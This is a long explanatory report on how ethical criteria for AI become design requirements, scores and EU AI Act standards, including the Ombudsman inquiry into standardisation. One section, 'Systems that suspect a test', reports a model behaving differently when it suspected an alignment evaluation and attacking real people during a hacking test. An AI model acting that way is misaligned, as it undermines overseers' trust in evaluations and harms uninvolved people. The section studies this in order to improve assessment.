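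The review found that researchers often confuse trust, which is an attitude, with trustworthiness, which is what would justify it. Some measured a system's error rates. Others asked users to rate the system or counted how often users followed it, although users can follow a bad system and ignore a good one. Thirty-four of the 43 papers describe no explicit check that the study measured what it was meant to measure or that the system met its requirements. The most common method in the other nine was a survey, which can show that people find a system trustworthy but not that their judgment is correct.

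## How are ethical criteria turned into design requirements and scores?

A survey can show that people find a loan program trustworthy, but engineers need to know what to build, and assessors need something to check. Operationalisation means turning an abstract concept into something people can test, measure or require. Design teams do this when they turn a value such as respect into features, and assessors when they rate the finished system. Both have to make further value choices, which can be hard to see in a completed checklist or score.

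### From a value to a requirement

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, brings moral values into a technology from the start of a project. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) explains that the team typically begins by working out whom the technology will affect, including people who never use it. For a bank's loan software, the loan officers are direct stakeholders and an applicant's family are indirect ones. The team then asks what these people value, but doesn't have to accept every answer. If some customers want the bank to turn foreigners away, that is no reason to build software that does. Van de Poel suggests that stakeholders deliberate together about which values are moral ones, rather than leaving designers or their clients to decide alone.

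In 2013 Van de Poel had already proposed a tool for the next step, the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule for respecting the value in a particular setting, and a requirement is specific enough for an engineer to build and test. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) gives the example of a henhouse. Animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm, and a floor area of at least 450 square centimetres per hen is a requirement. That area is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, which covers about 624 square centimetres, so a farmer could meet the requirement exactly and a critic could still doubt that the hens had enough space.

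The table applies the hierarchy to a loan program.

| Level | Loan program | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Respect for applicants | What respect means |
| Norm | Applicants can contest a refusal | Whether this matters more than, for example, a quick answer |
| Requirement | Every refusal states the main reason and the figures behind it | Which reason is the main one |
| Requirement | The bank answers a challenge within 14 days | How long an applicant can reasonably wait |
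| Requirement | Someone who took no part in the refusal reviews the challenge | How much time and authority the reviewer gets |

The choice of what the value means, at the top of the hierarchy, has the largest effect. If respect means treating applicants as people who can give and receive reasons, they should be able to contest a refusal. But if it means applying the same rules to everyone, a reviewer who makes exceptions might violate it. The Delft institute's post criticises the usual picture of the hierarchy for leaving out this step and proposes a fourth level for it.

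Moving down the hierarchy also takes judgement. IoF2020's guide for designers, *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, points out that the steps are not deductive. For example, a right to contest a refusal does not logically imply 14 days rather than ten. A team can still recognise a bad translation by asking whether the bank could meet every requirement and break the norm. The bank in the table could do this by giving its reviewer two minutes per file and no power to overturn decisions. The team should therefore add requirements for the reviewer's time and authority.

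The team can also check the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for. If the bank accepts challenges only by registered letter, and the best reason anyone can give is that this keeps the number of challenges down, the requirement serves the bank's convenience rather than respect for applicants.

The method starts once somebody has decided what to build. When an audience member asked van de Poel whether designers who care about animal welfare should refuse to design battery cages, he agreed that the question matters morally but said the approach doesn't cover it. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised the same kind of question about Smart Check.

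### When requirements conflict

Suppose the bank receives 600 challenges a week and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all takes 300 hours, a week's work for about nine people. If the bank has only three reviewers, working a total of 105 hours a week, it can either keep up by spending ten and a half minutes on each file or review each file carefully and miss the 14-day deadline.

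Reviews can also conflict with privacy, because the bank has to keep an applicant's data long enough for a reviewer to examine it. How serious the conflict is depends on what privacy means, and Van de Poel describes three conceptions. If privacy is secrecy, the bank should collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. If privacy is control, applicants should decide what the bank shares and with whom. If privacy is what Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, information should go only where people would find it appropriate, so a reviewer may open the file but the marketing department may not.

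Under contextual integrity, the bank can resolve the conflict by restricting the file to reviewers and deleting it when the deadline for a challenge has passed. Van de Poel calls this strategy respecification, which means looking for another adequate interpretation of a value that removes the conflict. It is often sensible, but a team under pressure can use it to pick whichever meaning of privacy requires the least work. A team may also find a new design that avoids the conflict. For example, the bank could show applicants the figures before the program decides, so that someone who has paid off a car loan can correct the record without needing a review.

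When neither strategy works, the team has to trade the values off. It can score them on a common scale and look for the design with the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis, or it can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. These approaches can favour different designs, as the scoring example below shows.

Sometimes the conflict is between people. A compromise can leave out those with little power, and van de Poel warns that it may be morally unacceptable even if the strongest parties accept it. Value sensitive design offers some protection by telling designers to avoid "value dams", which are features that some stakeholders strongly oppose. By that rule, the Participation Council's opposition would have counted heavily against Smart Check. People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A consumer group might want human reviewers out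 of respect for applicants, while the bank's managers want them because the program turns away good customers.

### Making it a company's routine

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, sets out how design teams can turn ethical values into requirements as part of a company's development process. The team describes how people will use the system, collects and ranks the values at stake, writes requirements for the most important ones, and designs the system to reduce the risk of violating them. It records its decisions in a register so that an auditor can trace a requirement back to the value behind it.

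Under the standard, teams look at the system through several ethical theories. For the loan program, they might ask who a wrong refusal would harm, what the bank owes applicants regardless of the consequences, and whether relying on the program will make loan officers careless. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) finds that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, which supports using more than one. But IEEE 7000 prescribes only a process, so a company could follow every step and still give a harm to applicants a low rank.

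Requirements can also be too weak or too vague. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) sketches how a team might specify a program that screens job applications. One sample requirement is that a plain-language explanation must accompany every decision. Engineers can build that, but a fluent, false explanation would satisfy the requirement. Another is that the system must comply with the EU's AI Act, which leaves the engineers to find out what compliance involves. The sketch lists personnel staff, data scientists, lawyers and regulators as the people to consult, and has the personnel department define how the program ranks people. It doesn't mention consulting job applicants, who might have pointed out that an explanation is little use if nobody will reconsider the decision.

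### Documents for data and models

Engineers often train models on data that someone else collected for another purpose. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet answering standard questions about how the data were collected, whom they represent and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which provide similar documentation for trained models and report how well a model works for different groups.

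*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports a University of Maryland study of whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd gave 23 engineers and students a deliberately troubling task. A chain of jewellery shops wanted a program to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. All the participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do, without knowing that the study was about ethics.

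Boyd says that datasheets helped engineers notice ethical problems earlier and more often, meaning that seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised a problem while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. Most of the others mentioned a problem only in the interview afterwards. Boyd couldn't reliably measure how long each person took to notice a problem, because some people's concern seemed to grow gradually.

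The result is encouraging but uncertain. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of datasheets about 15% of the time. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to racial bias in policing.

The engineers' comments as they read the datasheet add to the evidence. One engineer repeatedly dismissed parts of it as irrelevant to the task, but began to feel uncomfortable and think beyond the task after reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in the photographs. The datasheet prompted six such moments of recognition, half of them during technical passages, such as those on how the photographs were selected. Plain facts about data can therefore lead engineers to consider ethical questions that nobody has asked them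 directly.

Boyd asked the engineers directly about ethical or legal issues, and by the end of their interviews all but one had named a problem. The exception had a datasheet but hadn't opened it. Asking the question may therefore achieve much of what a long document does, though Boyd suspects that engineers asked at every weekly meeting would soon say "no" out of habit, and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

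After noticing the bias, the engineers disagreed about how to correct it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, and others wanted them to match the population of the United States. Others wanted equal numbers from each group, or whatever mixture made the program equally accurate for everyone. One suggested matching the population of criminals. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one of them decided against it. Someone still has to choose the right mixture, even when a datasheet reports who is in the data.

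### Arguing from evidence to a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets some goal. Engineers have long used such arguments to defend the safety of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the loan program, the main claim might be that applicants can get wrong refusals corrected. The argument could rest on three smaller claims:

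- The stated reasons are true. As evidence, the bank reruns a sample of refused applications after changing the figure that it gave as the reason, and checks that the result changes.
- Reviewers catch mistakes. As evidence, the bank plants errors in 100 files, and reviewers find 90 of them.
- Applicants who were wrongly refused use the procedure. As evidence, the bank investigates a random sample of refusals and finds that one in five of the wrongly refused applicants had challenged the decision.

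If these figures are typical, the bank corrects only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of its wrong refusals. The bank could meet every requirement in the values hierarchy and still be unable to support the main claim. A list of features would not reveal this, because it doesn't show how the features are supposed to work together.

The weakness of assurance cases is that their writers usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because its writers already assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An assurance case is more useful if someone outside the project has the time and the incentive to attack it.

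### Seven requirements and three ways to check them

Assessors need criteria that apply to many systems. The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines provide seven requirements, which appear in the table as questions about a loan program.

| Requirement | A question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can a loan officer overrule the program? |
| Technical robustness and safety | What happens if a credit agency's data fail to arrive? |
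| Privacy and data governance | Who can open an applicant's file? |
| Transparency | Can the bank trace which data led to a refusal? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the program wrongly refuse one group more often than another? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the program cut off credit to whole neighbourhoods? |
| Accountability | Can an outside auditor examine the program? |

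In 2020 the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which breaks the seven requirements into checklists that companies use to assess themselves. Self-assessment is inexpensive, and the questions can reveal gaps that nobody had thought about. But many are about whether the company has considered something or put a process in place, so a company can often answer "yes" without showing that the process works.

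The VCIO (values, criteria, indicators, observables) model reduces this freedom. A group led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung presented it in 2020. An assessor of the loan program could start with transparency as the value. A criterion might be that applicants can understand a refusal, and an indicator might be what the bank tells them. The observables are the possible answers, ranked. The highest is that the bank states the figures it used and what would have changed the decision, a lower one is that it gives only a general reason, and the lowest is that it gives no reason. Two assessors who read the same letters should usually agree on which answer applies.

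The group proposed showing the results on a label like a refrigerator's energy label, with a grade from A to G for each value. The comparison is slightly misleading because a refrigerator's grade depends on how much electricity it uses, and everyone prefers to use less, whereas whoever writes the observables for a loan program has to decide, for instance, whether a short explanation that everyone understands deserves a better grade than a complete one that few people understand. Grading each value separately at least prevents a good grade for privacy from hiding a poor one for fairness.

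Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed, relies on discussion instead of fixed answers. A team of outside specialists, such as doctors, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, checks that no member has a conflict of interest, then works through scenarios of how people use the system. The members describe the problems they see in their own words before matching them to the seven requirements.

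One of their early cases was the Danish emergency-call program that Robbins had defended. In a randomised trial, its alerts didn't significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that operators recognised, so the inspectors had to consider whether operators were ignoring alerts they couldn't understand. They also considered whether the program might work less well for some groups of callers. A self-assessment by the program's makers might have missed the first problem, which concerned how people used the program rather than its accuracy. But an inspection takes many specialists a long time, and a different team might find different problems.

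### What a total score contains

A buyer comparing products may want a single number. Suppose an assessor has rated two loan programs from 0 to 1 on three of the requirements.

| | Fairness | Robustness | Transparency | Equal weights | Fairness counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.725 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.675 |

System B has the higher total if the three scores have equal weight, but system A does if fairness counts for half and the others for a quarter each. If fairness has weight w and the other two scores share the rest equally, A's total is 0.55 + 0.35w and B's is 0.75 − 0.15w. The totals are equal when w is 0.4, so A is the better choice for anyone who gives fairness more than 40% of the weight.

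If the buyer instead requires at least 0.6 on every criterion, A fails because of its robustness score, however fair it is. If the minimum is 0.65, both systems fail and the buyer should keep looking or do without, whereas choosing by average score always selects a system, even when neither is good enough to use.

Van de Poel's two ways of trading values off are a weighted average and a minimum score. With a weighted average, more fairness can make up for less robustness. This may be reasonable when two solid products differ slightly, but much less so if a robustness score of 0.5 means that attackers can easily alter people's credit records, because a fair rule applied to false records doesn't help the applicants. A minimum avoids that problem, but how far a system exceeds it makes no difference, and a system can be rejected for missing it by a hundredth.

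Assessors also make value choices before they add up the scores. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants in one group and 4% in another. An assessor who subtracts the difference from 1 gives it 0.98 for fairness, while one who divides the smaller rate by the larger gives it 0.5. Both formulas are simple and easy to defend, and the choice between them could easily matter more than the weights.

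Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to make assessment less subjective by borrowing two algorithms for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. TrustRank adds a list of pages that people have chosen to trust, and trust spreads from these along the links. Papademas and colleagues replace the pages with the components of an AI system and aspects of the seven requirements, such as accuracy. A link from one to another means that the first relies on the second. The TrustRank score of an item p is

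TR(p) = (1 − α) × S(p) + α × sum of TR(q)/L(q) over every item q that links to p,

where S(p) is 1 if p is on the trusted list and 0 if it isn't, L(q) is the number of links that lead out of q, and α sets how much the links matter compared with the list. The program repeats this calculation, rescaling the scores to add up to 1 each time, until they stop changing.

In their hypothetical system, technical robustness has four aspects. One of them, resilience to attack, scores 0.0987 if the assessor puts all four on the trusted list, and 0 if the assessor lists only accuracy and reliability. The score changes even though the system is the same and nobody has tried to attack it. Because the scores add up to 1, engineers could not raise all of them even by improving every part of the system.

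The method therefore moves the subjective judgement to the choice of trusted items and links. Papademas and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that connections alone can't capture trustworthiness and doubting that any mechanism could assess it without human oversight. A map of which components depend on one another could still help engineers decide what to test first.

### Principles without a profession

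Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. The field had borrowed its principles from medicine, but medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them duties. They have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles to cases, and they can lose the right to practise if they betray a patient. An engineer at a bank works for the bank, not the applicants, and needs no licence to write software. One of Boyd's participants said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

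The methods described above answer part of this criticism. Values hierarchies and datasheets are attempts to supply the missing ways of applying principles, although few such methods have been tested even as modestly as in Boyd's study. They create no duties for engineers toward the people their systems affect, and no penalties for ignoring a problem. Legislators can impose such duties on companies instead, and a company that faces a fine has more reason to listen to an engineer who raises a problem.

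Rules can also encourage box-ticking. *Character comes from practice* (Bezuidenhout and Ratti, 2024) describes how this happened to ethics training for American scientists. Research funders made the training compulsory from 1989, hoping to improve researchers' character and judgement, but many researchers came to see it as bureaucracy, separate from their real work. Bezuidenhout and Ratti want data scientists to learn ethics through repetitive tasks such as cleaning data, where they make many of their value choices without noticing.

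Checklists can still be useful. A company can tick off "Did you consider the needs of applicants?" after a short meeting, but to answer "How many of last month's wrong refusals did reviewers overturn?" it has to work to find a figure that someone else can check. It can answer the second kind of question thoughtlessly too, but that is harder to do without leaving evidence.

Even conscientious engineers may struggle to connect ethical questions to their work. *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) distinguishes functional trustworthiness (how to build a reliable system) from normative trustworthiness (the rules it must follow). Developers had trouble translating the EU's privacy law into software, and Di Scala and colleagues expect the same with the AI Act. They propose a shared vocabulary for developers to describe what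 each component does and which requirements it helps or hinders. For example, a recommender system might support robustness by giving consistent results but increase bias by favouring items that are already popular.

Such links would help a developer find the relevant norms, but they wouldn't show how much bias is too much or whether consistency is worth it. Di Scala and colleagues say their tool should inform an assessment and not serve as a stamp of approval, which is wise, since a company would have a strong incentive to advertise it as one.

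### Systems that suspect a test

A language model may answer differently when it recognises signs of a test, whereas a points system for loans gives the same answer whether an assessor or an applicant enters the figures. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the aims its developers intended.

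A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic's own figures, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, are more relevant. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount its good results.

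A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could score much higher than it should. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 trials and behaves perfectly in all of them, but breaks a rule in ten of the other 40. An assessor would record a success rate of 99%, but the model's failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test would be 25%, which is the figure that matters to a company about to use it. Running more trials of the same kind wouldn't correct the score.

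*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations, where the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

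Assessors can make tests more realistic, or vary the signs that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also keep checking a system once it is in use, which van de Poel recommends for any technology because some effects appear only then. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications could have reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals each month. The model would be less likely to treat those applications as tests, since they would look like all the others when it assessed them.

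## Who decides what the law counts as trustworthy?

Most of these assessment methods are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is compulsory. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as programs that score loan applicants, are very general. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Most of the detail will come from technical standards written by private organisations.

### How a broad requirement becomes a standard

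The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators state the essential requirements, and engineers work out how to meet them. For AI, the method has five steps:

1. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of standards bodies from 34 countries, to write standards for meeting those requirements.
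3. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Its experts join through national bodies, such as Germany's DIN.
4. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment on a draft, and then normally vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited one, the authorities must presume that a developer who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

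Developers may ignore the standards, but they would then have to defend their own reading of "appropriate". *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to show that a product complies with EU safety law.

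Even a limit on lead in toy paint involves a judgement about acceptable harm. But hardly anyone disputes that poisoning children is bad, whereas people disagree deeply about what makes a loan decision fair. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that protecting fundamental rights through product safety law might be a new challenge. Whoever writes the standard on accuracy must choose the metrics, how to weigh them, the test data and what result is acceptable, or leave those choices to developers.

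### What the committee has produced

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and a later one. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the missing standards were one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as credit, hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

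The Commission cited the first standard for the Act on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a bank that buys a loan program from a compliant company still doesn't know how often the program is wrong. The table shows the latest reported stage of this standard and of five drafts, marked "prEN".

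| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to the Commission before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Open for public comment in October 2026 |

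The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published in February by the European trade union confederation ETUC, gives the stage of the risk management draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the German dates. JTC 21 has published 18 standards and is developing 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. One of the published standards sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

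The three parts of prEN 18229 make up the "AI trustworthiness framework". Part 1 was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight now has its own part, and transparency no longer appears in any of the titles. The draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has a short section on instructions for use, which are central to the Act's duty of transparency towards the organisations that use a system. The Commission's request includes that duty, so the standards will have to cover the rest of it somewhere.

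The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. It refers their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the same presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### One standard for every kind of system

The logging draft applies to every sector, so it can't list everything that a loan program or a medical scanner should record. It includes requirements for how developers decide which events to log. A team building a loan program might record each time a loan officer overrules it. If the team leaves this out, nobody can later check whether the officers approve whatever the program recommends.

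Accuracy is harder to standardise. Suppose a standard required every high-risk system to be right 95% of the time. A program that labels every mole benign could pass, while programs that predict reoffending would fail, however carefully a court used them. A standard that required "sufficient" accuracy would fit both cases but give developers no more guidance than the Act does.

The European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make this difficulty worse. Under them, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. An engineer can easily write a reproducible test of how many melanomas an app misses, but has to interpret "appropriate" to say which result passes. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that how detailed the technical requirements should be was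 one of the main problems.

The committee could write conditional rules for particular uses. For example, a standard could require an app that replaces visits to a dermatologist to miss no more melanomas than dermatologists do. This rule would cover every such app and still take account of how doctors use it. But the committee would need a rule for each important use, and it is already late with the general standards.

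### The choice returns to the developer

The draft standard on bias doesn't set thresholds itself. As Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the draft acknowledges that a system can't do equally well on every measure of fairness. Developers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they choose and justify a measure and, before running the test, set the largest error they will tolerate. They record these decisions in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

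Napolitano imagines a program that screens job applications from 100 people with blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 people with red shoes, 20 of them qualified. Suppose it recommends 40 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants with blue shoes, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified applicants with red shoes.

| Measure | Blue shoes | Red shoes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants recommended | 45% | 24% | 21 points |
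| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Share of unqualified applicants recommended | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% | 22 points |

With a tolerance of five points, the program passes the second and third measures and fails the other two. A developer who expected this result could justify the second measure by arguing that qualified people deserve an equal chance. That argument is reasonable, but so is the reply that past discrimination left red-shoe applicants with fewer qualifications, and that the program would perpetuate this discrimination.

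The draft restricts developers in useful ways. They can't run the test and then pick whichever measure makes the system look best. They also have to show that the system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until somebody proves otherwise. An authority can read the justification and reject it.

The applicants have no right to see the bias profile. Napolitano objects that people cannot contest what they cannot see, and that most high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit need no outside audit before they go on sale. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. If an employer interviewed all the blue-shoe applicants the program recommended but only half the red-shoe ones, the required tests wouldn't detect it.

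Outsiders have sometimes found discrimination that a company didn't report. The campaign group Global Witness discovered that Facebook had shown French job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and those for mechanics 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded in 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithm aims to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Under the draft, a company could put an argument like this in its bias profile, and an authority would have to decide whether it was good enough.

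### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In December 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, sent the European Commission questions about JTC 21, which doesn't publish its minutes or a list of its members. The Commission answered in January 2025 that data protection and copyright prevented publication, and that anyone interested could ask to join the committee through a national standards body. It added that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce or for how they produce it.

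The group took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in July 2025. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice:

- *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from a dispute over stone supplied for a building in Dublin. The Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and noted that the Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".
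- In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups wanted free access to several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them because they form part of EU law.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the drafting should therefore be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

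The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In the letter announcing it, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, and that the Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with the case law.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission said that the group had quoted it incompletely, because it had also mentioned its power to endorse or reject finished standards. It accepted that it must monitor the work, and reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, without a vote. But it maintained that it may not interfere in the "technical content" of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the Act's requirements. (The original answer had disclaimed responsibility for all the content, not only the technical part.)

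This position assumes that people can separate technical content from the questions of rights that the Act leaves open. Choosing between the measures in the shoe example is both a technical question and a question of rights. If two measures are compatible with the Act, the Commission would apparently have no grounds to prefer one, even though each favours different applicants.

The Commission also rejected the argument from *Public.Resource.Org*. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so in the Commission's view the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. Releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright in their standards and sell them. The Commission may be right about the law, but its position means the public gains a right to read a standard only after the experts have made their choices, and may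 never learn which alternatives they rejected.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho praised the Commission's detailed answers but noted that the Court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

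The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later.

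The Ombudsman was judging how well the Commission had done its job, not whether the EU should have given private committees so much influence over rights. The Commission had cited only one AI standard by then, so it had not yet had to review the hardest cases, such as accuracy and bias.

### Whether the committees should have this influence

De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité par le Règlement (UE)*, considers the legitimacy of fairness standards in terms of input (roughly, who has a say), output (how good the results are) and throughput (how well the process works). Defenders of the EU's method appeal mainly to the results. They argue that developers know what they can measure and build, and will have to apply the standards, so rules written without them might be unworkable. Critics object mainly to who takes part and how secretive the process is.

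Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% (about 13 people) from civil society. In January 2025 the Commission conceded that industry had a majority. A year later it cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. Both counts could be accurate, because the committee may have changed or the survey may have counted consultants as independent experts. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

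The number of members also doesn't measure influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, and some have leading roles. The trade union confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and a small business association leads the working group on risk management. But the union confederation receives only about €366,000 a year on average for its work on all European standards, not just those on AI. The Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

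The critics' evidence about particular companies is weaker. They pointed out that JTC 21 held a full meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that the next meeting was at a university in Bath. Minutes would be much better evidence than a venue, which shows little about who wrote the standards.

The Commission has a good reason not to apply all its rules for expert groups. The rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude everyone who works for an AI developer. That reason doesn't apply to publishing the names of experts' employers, which would let people take an expert's interests into account without losing the expertise.

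Defenders also point to safeguards outside the committee. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard. For AI, the public enquiry is a weaker safeguard than usual. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies defend a decision to skip the final vote on a draft if the result of the enquiry is positive, and to deal with any comments in the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, but companies could follow a standard before a serious flaw found during the enquiry is fixed.

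A formal objection can come only after the Commission has cited the standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Someone who has been refused a loan can't start this procedure. The right to object is still valuable because it lets elected politicians challenge a standard that damages people's rights, but they would have to notice the problem in a long technical document.

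The Commission could also write its own rules, called common specifications, if it found the standards inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. In October 2026 it proposed clarifying when it may use them, as part of a wider reform. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes that reform. Common specifications would suit questions that engineers have no special authority to answer, such as which measure of fairness a welfare office must use. JTC 21 could then concentrate on how to test for that measure. Officials would still need engineers to explain what each measure does, but would have to defend their choice to the Parliament and the member states.

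### The voluntary framework in the United States

In the United States, a government agency, NIST, wrote its 2023 risk framework itself and published it free of charge. The framework is voluntary, and following it creates no general presumption that a company has obeyed the law. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so developers in the United States set their own thresholds, much as European developers may under the draft on bias. American developers don't have to prepare a bias profile for an authority, but they also gain no legal advantage from preparing one.

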